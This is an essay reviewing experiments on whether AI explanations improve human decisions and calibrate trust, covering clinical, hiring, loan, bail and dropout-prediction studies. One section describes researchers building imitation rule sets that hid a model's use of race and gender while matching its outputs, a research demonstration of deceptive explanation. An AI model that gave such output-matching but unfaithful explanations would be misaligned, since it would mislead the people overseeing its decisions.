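The exceptions show that explanations can raise or lower accuracy. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), participants judged whether a meal's fat content was above a threshold. Haag reports that examples of similar meals helped them notice the AI's errors, and that they did better than people who saw only its predictions. In an investment game run by Bauer and colleagues (2023), participants decided whether to lend to borrowers. LIME scores changed how much weight they gave to each fact about a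 borrower, which sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions and do worse than people without explanations.

Other participants predicted incomes from census records, or judged whether a defendant would reoffend. These are mostly short exercises with two possible answers. But our tutor has met the student, can phone her, and will see over the following years which flags were right. We can't tell from the pooled figure whether this would make explanations more useful to the tutor, because she has more to compare them with, or less useful, because she already knows much of what they contain.

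Haag's meta-analysis measured only accuracy, not decision time, mental effort or long-term learning. Most of the studies reported too little about the quality of their explanations to test whether better ones helped more. Haag suggests that an explanation works when its form fits the mental work a task requires. This is a plausible hypothesis, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit.

Accuracy also combines two effects: how much of the AI's advice people follow and how well they tell right advice from wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow two thirds of its advice. They get every decision right if the outputs they reject are all wrong, but only a third right if the outputs they reject are all correct. As people follow more of the advice, their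 accuracy must move closer to the AI's.

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone spot an error. If it only makes people more willing to agree with the AI, their accuracy goes up when the AI is better than they are and down when it is worse.

### The experiment that lowered expectations

Many researchers hoped for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, and they expected explanations to help achieve it.

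Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether AI explanations make people's decisions more accurate in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school entrance exam. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw highlighted words that supported the answer, chosen by LIME or by human experts. According to Haag's summary, AI support with explanations improved accuracy overall, but explanations also made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

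That result changed what the field expected because it showed that explanations could increase people's agreement with an AI without improving their judgement. Researchers had hoped that explanations would lead people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Later papers often cite the experiment as a warning. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes it as evidence that explanations can undermine complementary performance, because people sometimes defer to the AI instead of evaluating its suggestions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among several studies in which explanations or confidence figures did not reliably improve people's sense of when to rely on an AI, and could make overreliance worse.

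Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) made the first attempt to pool experiments on AI explanations in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and found nine articles they could combine. People performed better with AI predictions and explanations than with no AI support, by a standardized mean difference of 0.59. Adding explanations to AI predictions improved performance by only 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They concluded that explanations had no detectable effect on performance beyond that of the AI's predictions.

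Haag's estimate of 0.09 is almost the same as Schemmer and colleagues'. It is statistically significant because a comparison with 7,706 participants gives a more precise estimate than one with 999, so the newer analysis doesn't show that explanations have become more effective since 2022. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated that the true effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. An organisation planning to introduce explanations could therefore have expected anything from a substantial loss of accuracy to a substantial gain.

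The two meta-analyses also use different definitions of an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence figure, such as "72% sure", as an explanation, while Haag counted it as part of ordinary AI advice. Haag therefore compared explanations such as highlighted words sometimes with advice that included a confidence figure and sometimes with an answer alone. This could make the benefit of explanations look smaller or larger depending on which studies a meta-analysis includes.

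### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Doctors might examine an explanation more carefully than the participants in these experiments, most of whom had little at stake. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays and test results. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

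Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI. They then assessed six more with a model's predictions, and for three of those six the researchers deliberately used a biased model. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap on the X-ray marking the areas that most influenced the prediction.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for a reasonably accurate model highlighted relevant parts of the lungs, while those for the model that relied on age highlighted signs such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these faults to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them.

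Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Heatmaps reduced the loss by about two points, but the uncertainty range runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the difference could easily be chance. According to The Hospitalist, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians became worse at ruling out diseases that patients did not have.

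This is stronger evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard than another small average effect would be. Someone who knew what to look for could have seen the fault in the heatmaps. The clinicians had medical training and the patient's other results, yet most of the harm remained. But the experiment was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average and had little experience with the system. A radiologist who had used the same heatmaps for a year might do better.

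### Brain scans where annotations helped

A study of brain scans had more encouraging results. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull. Each person reviewed the same 50 cases, in random order, in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Advice with annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult cases where the patient had a bleed.

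*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*) reports that when the AI's annotated advice was right, the odds that a participant made the correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI. For example, a participant who would have been right 80% of the time alone would be right 88% of the time with correct annotated advice. The AI was right in 80% of cases, and 50 of the participants were radiologists.

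The 1.84 figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself as well as any effect of the annotations. It also covers only cases where the advice was right, which leaves out any harm from wrong advice. The evidence about annotations specifically is the reduction in underreliance that Gaube and colleagues report.

They also found that rejecting right advice did more harm overall than following wrong advice. This may be partly because right advice is more common. With an AI that is right in 40 of 50 cases, each reader has 40 chances to reject right advice and only ten to follow wrong advice. Rejecting right advice can then do more harm in total even if people are more likely to err when the advice is wrong. With a less accurate AI, following wrong advice could do more harm.

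A third medical experiment better separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and then to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the order was fixed, some of that increase may also have come from what the surgeons learned in the earlier rounds.

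### Why the medical results differ

The brain-scan and *JAMA* studies conflict less than they seem to. Gaube and colleagues used an AI that was usually right, with readers who often rejected its good advice, so anything that persuaded them to agree more often would tend to improve accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would reject advice from a model with a systematic fault. Even in their study, clinicians' average accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps when the model was sound. Explanations could therefore reduce underreliance while doing little to prevent overreliance.

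It matters whether people in a given workplace more often reject good advice or accept bad advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and heart traces, in which more than 300 medical professionals made their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The advice raised accuracy by only two percentage points on average, and rejecting good advice was a more common problem than accepting bad advice. But *AI, Take the Wheel* cites an experiment in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's wrong suggestions. The answer is not the same across medicine, let alone across universities or welfare offices.

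The explanations also gave people different kinds of information. An annotation on a brain scan can mark a possible bleed, which a radiologist can then check. The *JAMA* heatmap showed which areas of the image had influenced a model. To use it, a clinician had to know what such a heatmap means, notice that the highlighted bones were irrelevant, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. She still had to judge whether the patient had pneumonia without any help from the heatmap.

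If this account is right, a link to the student's attendance record would help a tutor more than a score of 0.30 for absences, because she could check the record for mistakes. But the two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and AI accuracy, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. A proper test would show the same clinicians both kinds of explanation, with both sound and faulty models.

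### Whether explanations expose unfair outputs

A system can also make errors that consistently disadvantage someone. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using the applicants' CVs and an AI's suitability scores. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also received explanations of the scores.

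The researchers expected explanations to help people notice when a score clashed with a CV. Participants could adjust each score by any amount, so the experiment could detect partial influence that a choice between accepting and rejecting the score would miss. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference. When the scores were too low, participants who had read explanations raised the scores, but by less than those who had seen only the number, which left underrated applicants worse off.

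De-Arteaga, Schoeffer and Kühl tested whether explanations work better when they show a suspicious reason for a prediction. They used an AI that processed 134,436 short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants read biographies and decided whether to override the AI's predictions. Some explanations highlighted words related to the job, such as "research" or "schools", while others highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she".

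Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than the ones people made after seeing job-related words.

The participants' suspicion was reasonable, since a person's gender should not determine whether a system calls her a teacher or a professor, but it wasn't enough to identify which predictions to change. Suppose the model is more likely to predict "teacher" when a text contains the word "she". It will be wrong about some women who are professors and right about many who are teachers, with "she" highlighted in both cases. A participant who overrides every such prediction will correct the errors about professors but introduce new ones about teachers.

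The participants would have needed other evidence about each person, such as a job title or a list of publications, to know which was which. They also couldn't measure the bias one biography at a time, because bias is often visible only across everyone a system has judged, as Edwards and Veale point out.

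## Whether explanations raise trust, and whether the trust is deserved

Organisations often explain their AI systems in the hope that people will trust them more. On average this works to some extent. Researchers who pooled 90 studies found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them. A correlation of 0.3, for example, is conventionally considered moderate, and would mean that explainability accounts for 9% of the variation in trust (0.3 squared is 0.09).

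Trust also depends on how good the advice is. De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, had 211 people play an online game in which they decided whether to eat mushrooms, with advice from an AI. Everyone played twice, once with an AI that was right 96% of the time and once with one that was right 60%. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 7, trust averaged 5.3 for the more accurate AI and 4.1 for the less accurate one. Explanations mattered less. Trust averaged 5.0 among people who saw LIME scores and 4.5 among those who saw no explanation, while counterfactual explanations made no significant difference.

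The players learned after each mushroom whether they had chosen well, but our tutor may wait a year to find out whether a flagged student leaves. She therefore has less evidence about the system's accuracy and more reason to rely on the explanation.

A positive correlation between explanations and trust doesn't show that the extra trust is deserved. Suppose a university tries explanations on two dropout systems, one right in 80 of 100 cases and the other in 50, and tutors' trust in each rises from 4 to 5. Half of that increase is trust in a system that is wrong half the time. Something like this happened in the mushroom game, where LIME scores raised reported trust about as much for a poor AI as for a good one.

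If trust depends on the content of an explanation, it should fall when researchers keep the system the same and make the explanation worse.

### Explanations with no content

In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues approached people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher asked to copy five pages, 60% agreed if they were given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to anyone using a photocopier.

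Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a fictional mother who disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten saw no explanations and ten saw real ones, which described what the algorithm calculated and how certain it was. The other ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

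| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Because the groups were small and all the participants had a background in IT, Eiband and colleagues describe the pattern without testing it statistically. The "empty" explanations also had some content. One promised that people would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it, and all four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The promise may have persuaded them more than the word "because" alone.

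*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) uses a cleaner test, in which the empty explanation is a real one written for a different case. Participants classified the size of a model's error using the model's inputs, SHAP scores and performance figures. Some also received a prose explanation written for that prediction, and others received one written for another prediction. Accuracy was 45.0% with no prose, 47.9% with the right explanation and 45.8% with the mismatched one, and the differences were not significant. Average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. Only the right explanation raised confidence significantly, although the mismatched one came very close to doing so. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the prose did little for accuracy, and weaker evidence that any prose explanation raises confidence, even one written for the wrong case.

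People can also resist explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Some participants saw bogus explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI reached its answer. They were less likely to follow the AI than participants who saw no explanation. Most people leaned towards their own intuition.

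Explanations that make little sense to people can lower trust too much. In an image classification experiment reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when it gave such explanations. They paid attention to the content of the explanations, but they treated a sensible-looking reason as a sign of accuracy. A tutor could similarly underestimate an accurate system for predicting dropout if it relied on something odd, such as the time of day when students log in.

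### Explanations that hide a bad rule

An institution with something to hide could exploit this. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how easily this could be done with a model for bail decisions, which predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime before trial. They first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should use. The students most wanted it to consider past jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender.

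The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring past jail terms and missed court dates. It was right about 83% of the time. They also produced three sets of simple rules that imitated its outputs. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

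| Rules the students saw | Match with the model's outputs | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules, including race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the gap between the first and last rows is too large to put down to chance.

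An imitation can leave out race and still match a model that uses it, because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case. If two features always have the same value, a model can use one and its explanation can use the other, and their outputs will always match. In the dropout system, if late fees and postcode were correlated closely enough, an explanation that listed late fees could reproduce nearly every flag from a model that used only postcodes. Researchers call this kind of match "fidelity". It is weaker than faithfulness as defined earlier, because it compares only outputs, not the reasons for them.

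The law students took care to check the explanations for race and gender, as their written reasons confirm, and nearly all of them refused to trust the model when those features were visible. But they wrongly assumed that a feature missing from the explanation was also missing from the model, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

Six other students could explore several explanations and ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The group was tiny, but the result fits Huang and Grote's proposal to let people test a model with their own "what if" questions.

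### Accurate details that don't help

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to deceive people. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) examines whether accurate information could have a similar effect. "Trust junk" is material in an explanation that makes a model seem more trustworthy but has no useful connection with how the model works.

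One model used a single rule to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. The rule was right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in the data passed and few were Black men. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

Eighty-three people reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. All of them saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note saying that computer scientists at a prestigious university, which it named, had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of that, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule.

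The third group followed the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two. It also followed the model more often when the model was wrong, in 89.3% of cases compared with 75.3%. Average trust scores were 16.8 for the first group, which had the least information, 20.1 for the second and 25.3 for the third, but only the difference between the first and third was significant.

The evidence on fairness is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. Ratings of racial fairness differed significantly, at 3.9 out of 7 in the group with the least information and 4.8 in each of the others. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody worked out the rule.

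Correll and colleagues also gave no group relevant information, such as how heavily the model weighed race, so their experiment can't show whether a useful explanation would have lowered trust. The bail experiment suggests it would.

Many of these details would look normal on a supplier's dashboard. An accuracy of 93.7% sounds impressive to a reader who doesn't know about the 94.8%. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so a reader could see Black men who had passed and not learn that the model would have failed every one of them. A university buying a system could ask for both missing figures, but only if its staff knew they were missing.

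### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people rated how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

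The difference makes sense, because people can easily tell whether they know the capital of France, but someone who has never had to explain how a zip works has no clear idea what a complete explanation would include. Being able to name its parts also feels like knowing how they work together.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who were reading SHAP scores. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the prediction. The researchers ran one study with 40 observed participants and another with 107 online workers. Participants felt they understood the model less well once the researchers had examined their understanding.

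SHAP scores may be especially likely to cause this. The lending model used only seven features, but it combined the votes of 100 decision trees. As in the dropout example, a single score per feature hides how features interact. A tutor who has seen such scores for a few flagged students might conclude that absences always add about the same risk. She would probably discover her mistake only if somebody asked her to predict the next student's score.

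This illusion could account for some of the trust that explanations produce. In the diet app experiment, more people felt they understood the algorithm after reading empty explanations than after real ones. In the bar exam experiment, the people with the least information were the most likely to notice that something important was missing. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that extra explanatory material may make a system feel more trustworthy without helping anyone understand it better. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that belief in authority could strengthen the illusion, because people may mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. The prestigious university in the bar exam experiment could have had that effect.

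In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people a language model's answers to difficult science and maths problems. Some people also saw the long working text that the model had generated before answering, and others saw an argument for the answer that a second model had written afterwards. In 83% of cases, people said the second model's argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although that model had played no part in reaching it. The figure for the first model's own text was 56.5%.

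None of these trust experiments tested the illusion directly, which would have required asking people to explain the system and then rate their trust again. The illusion also explains the bail experiment poorly, because the law students could understand the rules they were shown, but most of those rules weren't the model's.

### When more trust would be an improvement

Some people trust AI too little and do worse as a result. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, trained 360 people on five mushrooms with SHAP explanations and then gave them 20 more to classify. For each one, they could decide for themselves or, without first seeing its answer, hand the decision to an AI that was right 80% of the time. They gained points for correct decisions and lost points for wrong ones.

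Participants handed over only 35% of the decisions to the AI, although nearly nine in ten knew little or nothing about mushrooms. They got 44.8% of their own decisions wrong. That works out at an average of about seven mistakes in 20 mushrooms, compared with four if they had left every decision to the AI. An explanation that persuaded them to trust the AI more would have helped them, even if it taught them nothing about mushrooms.

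But everyone in this experiment had already seen explanations. Half of them could alter a mushroom's features and see how the SHAP scores changed, but they were no more willing than the rest to hand decisions to the AI. Five examples also give people very little evidence that an AI deserves trust. Telling them that it was right 80% of the time might have worked better.

Explanations can also lower trust, sometimes for good reason. The law students who saw race and gender in the bail model's rules rejected it, as a regulator would hope. But in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit goals and beliefs, people trusted a trustworthy system less when they got full explanations than when they got none. Contrastive explanations, which cover only why the agent did one thing instead of another, led to higher trust. The researchers suspect that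 the full explanations were too long or complicated. So neither a rise nor a fall in trust proves that people have become better judges of a system.

Another case for explanations doesn't depend on trust. If a tutor calls a student in because of a flag, the student has a fair claim to know why, even if the answer makes her trust the university less. She might learn that the system counts late fees against her, and object that she was waiting for a loan payment. A university that judged explanations by their effect on trust would count this one as a failure, even though it gave her what she needed to object. But this argument only supports giving her the true reason, and doesn't justify a dashboard of accurate but irrelevant charts, however much students like it.

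### What would show that trust follows quality

A good test varies the quality of the AI as well as the explanation, and records what people do. The mushroom game by de Brito Duarte and colleagues comes close to this. Questionnaire answers suggested that LIME scores raised trust in good and poor AIs alike, but players distinguished more between the two in how they acted. The table gives the share of recommendations they followed.

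| | AI right 96% of the time | AI right 60% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 84% | 84% | 0 points |
| Counterfactual | 84% | 81% | 3 points |
| LIME scores | 93% | 75% | 18 points |

Without explanations, people followed both AIs equally often, even though they found out after every mushroom whether they had chosen well. With LIME scores, they followed the good AI more and the poor one less. This is some of the better evidence that an explanation can help people judge a system, and the questionnaire alone would not have revealed it. The researchers think the scores may have helped by showing how uncertain each prediction was, in which case a simple confidence figure might have worked as well.

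These percentages still combine right and wrong recommendations. Palod and colleagues counted the two separately with their science and maths problems. The AI got half of the problems wrong, and the participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems alone.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
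| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People shown a one-sided argument accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Those shown arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as they should if their trust is deserved. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be chance, and the result needs repeating with many more people.

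Neither experiment included an empty explanation, which Eiband and colleagues recommend as a baseline so that researchers can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one. A university could easily add one to a trial of its dropout system. Using past students whose outcomes it knows, it could give some tutors the real reasons for each flag and others the reasons from a different student's flag. It could run the trial with both the current model and a deliberately faulty one. If tutors trusted the flags just as much with the wrong student's reasons, their trust could not have come from the content of the explanations.

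## Why people skip or misuse explanations, and designs meant to make them check

In most of the experiments so far, researchers showed people an explanation and measured what they did next. Many real systems show the output but give the reasons only when the user presses a button, which our tutor may never do.

### Choosing not to look

People often decline an explanation even when it is free. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people reviewed pairs of requests for real loans, each from an unemployed borrower who wanted $10,000 for living expenses. An AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both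 loans.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them.

Chan also varied how people earned their bonus. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the research, one group received a fixed 50 cents and the other a dollar that depended on repayment. The second group asked for the risk scores more often but was 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The gap was about 10 points when the experiment drew attention to checking for unfairness.

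For this group, an explanation could make the profitable choice uncomfortable. Some explanations showed that the AI had counted a borrower's race and gender towards her risk. People who learned this were 7.4 percentage points more likely to approve both loans, a rise from about 18% to 26%. Participants who wanted the dollar could avoid this discomfort by not reading the explanation.

The gap between the two bonus groups could also have come from a dislike of extra reading, so Chan ran a version with just as much to read but no race or gender details. The preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), describes replacing them with whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. The gap almost vanished in this version.

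Other participants disapproved of people who chose not to find out whether race and gender had played a part in a recommendation. They could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had a stake in repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation, and on average they took 13.3% of that person's earnings. According to Altiorem, the penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out.

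The bonus explains only part of the avoidance, though. It made a difference of about nine points, while more than half of the participants skipped the explanation. Many of them presumably thought it wasn't worth the effort, or that they would learn nothing useful from it.

One answer is to stop letting people choose whether to see explanations. Altiorem's summary suggests rules that require explanations in some cases or give auditors access to them. Showing every loan officer the explanation by default would take little effort and make it harder for them to claim ignorance, but it wouldn't ensure that they read it. An auditor whose pay doesn't depend on repayment has less reason to ignore the explanation.

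### Missing the moment when an explanation would help

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between money and fairness. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the gap was the reason.

They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable:

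| | The gap caused the label | Something else caused the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant doesn't know why the borrower wasn't working** | Label may well be right | Label may well be right |
| **Participant knows the borrower was studying** | Label is doubtful | Label may well be right |

The explanation makes little difference to the prediction in the top row, but in the bottom row the participant can use it to tell whether to doubt the AI. Yet people were willing to pay 25.6% less after they learned about the certificate, perhaps because they felt they now knew enough.

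Our tutor is in the same position when she knows that a flagged student is on a hospital placement. If she reasons as Chan's participants did, she will be less interested in the explanation just when it could expose a mistake.

When Chan's experiment guided people through the logic, the amount they would pay for an explanation rose by 23.7% instead of falling. A university could put the same guidance next to a flag: "Do you know something about this student that the system doesn't? Check whether the flag depends on it." That would take a few seconds to read. But Chan measured what people would pay for an explanation, and a tutor who values explanations more may still misread them.

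### Skimming

People who do open an explanation may barely read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used almost exactly our tutor's task. Its analysis covers 283 people who each reviewed 15 records of Portuguese university students and predicted who would drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and then gave a final answer. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw how much each fact had mattered, as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

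In one study, researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the option that was clearly wrong. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of all cases.

The 87% figure probably overstates how often people skim. The instruction was in the easiest case, where everybody's first answer was correct and the AI's suggestion matched it, so nobody had much reason to read on. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI's suggestion matched their first one as when it differed.

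Skimming didn't obviously hurt accuracy. Final answers were right 75.1% of the time when people took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20, perhaps because they spent longer on hard cases. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, slightly below the roughly 73% people would have reached by accepting every suggestion.

The more useful test is what people did when the AI's suggestion contradicted their first answer.

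| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanation, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People spent the longest on the text explanations and found them the most persuasive, though they gave the same information as the highlighting and the bar chart. For participants with no experience of AI, text was almost as persuasive when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so longer reading time is a poor sign that somebody is checking. The comparison between formats is rough because the text and bar-chart groups took part in a later round with a different AI.

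### When checking is worth the effort

Skimming an explanation can be a sensible way to save time. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain from it. They can accept the answer with almost no effort and risk an error, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to verify the answer.

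Suppose our tutor needs ten minutes to review a student's record from scratch. If checking the system's explanation takes nine minutes, she saves only one, and with forty flags waiting she may accept them all without checking. If it takes 30 seconds, checking becomes worthwhile. The explanation makes no difference in an easy case that she could judge in 20 seconds anyway. The account therefore predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

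Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits connected to the start, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The explanation showed the AI's route to its chosen exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance in easy or medium mazes, though the researchers had expected an effect in the medium ones. In hard mazes, people with highlighted routes accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit, and were more accurate overall.

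The researchers then made the explanation harder or easier to check in the hard mazes:

| Explanation | How a reader could find an error | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Written directions, such as "left, up, right" | Trace every step on the maze | About the same as with no explanation |
| Highlighted route | Look for a place where the line crosses a wall | Lower |
| Highlighted route that stops at a wall | See that the line doesn't reach the exit | Lower, with no clear difference from the full route |
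| Highlighted route that turns blue after crossing a wall | See the blue line | None |

The last result comes from only 15 people, who would have seen about three wrong answers each. It shows that overreliance can fall very low when an error is obvious, but a larger test is needed to confirm that it falls to zero.

In another experiment, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they got right, and they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the reward was higher. A final experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and fewer credits for one that also had an explanation, and the researchers adjusted the lower offer in response to their choices. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting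 than for written directions.

This seems to clash with Chan's result, in which people with money at stake were more likely to avoid explanations, but the incentives differed. In the maze task, an explanation could only help someone earn the bonus, because it showed which answers were wrong. In the loan experiment, following the AI was the profitable choice, and an explanation could only give people a reason to forgo the profit. So raising the stakes should encourage checking when people are rewarded for being right, but may discourage it when they are rewarded for a particular outcome. A tutor whose department rewarded her for clearing flags quickly would have the second kind of incentive.

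This account may also explain why many earlier experiments found little benefit from explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues point to the study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people could easily judge a review without help, while the explanations for the law school questions were about as hard to follow as the questions. They offer this as a possible interpretation and did not rerun the experiments.

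The larger problem is that a maze route is an unusually good explanation. It contains the proof of the answer, so anyone who follows it can see whether the exit is right. SHAP scores contain no such proof, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, so a tutor who reads "absences: 0.30" has no comparable way to spot an error. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task, and suggests that "maybe we need to build some."

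### Making people stop and think

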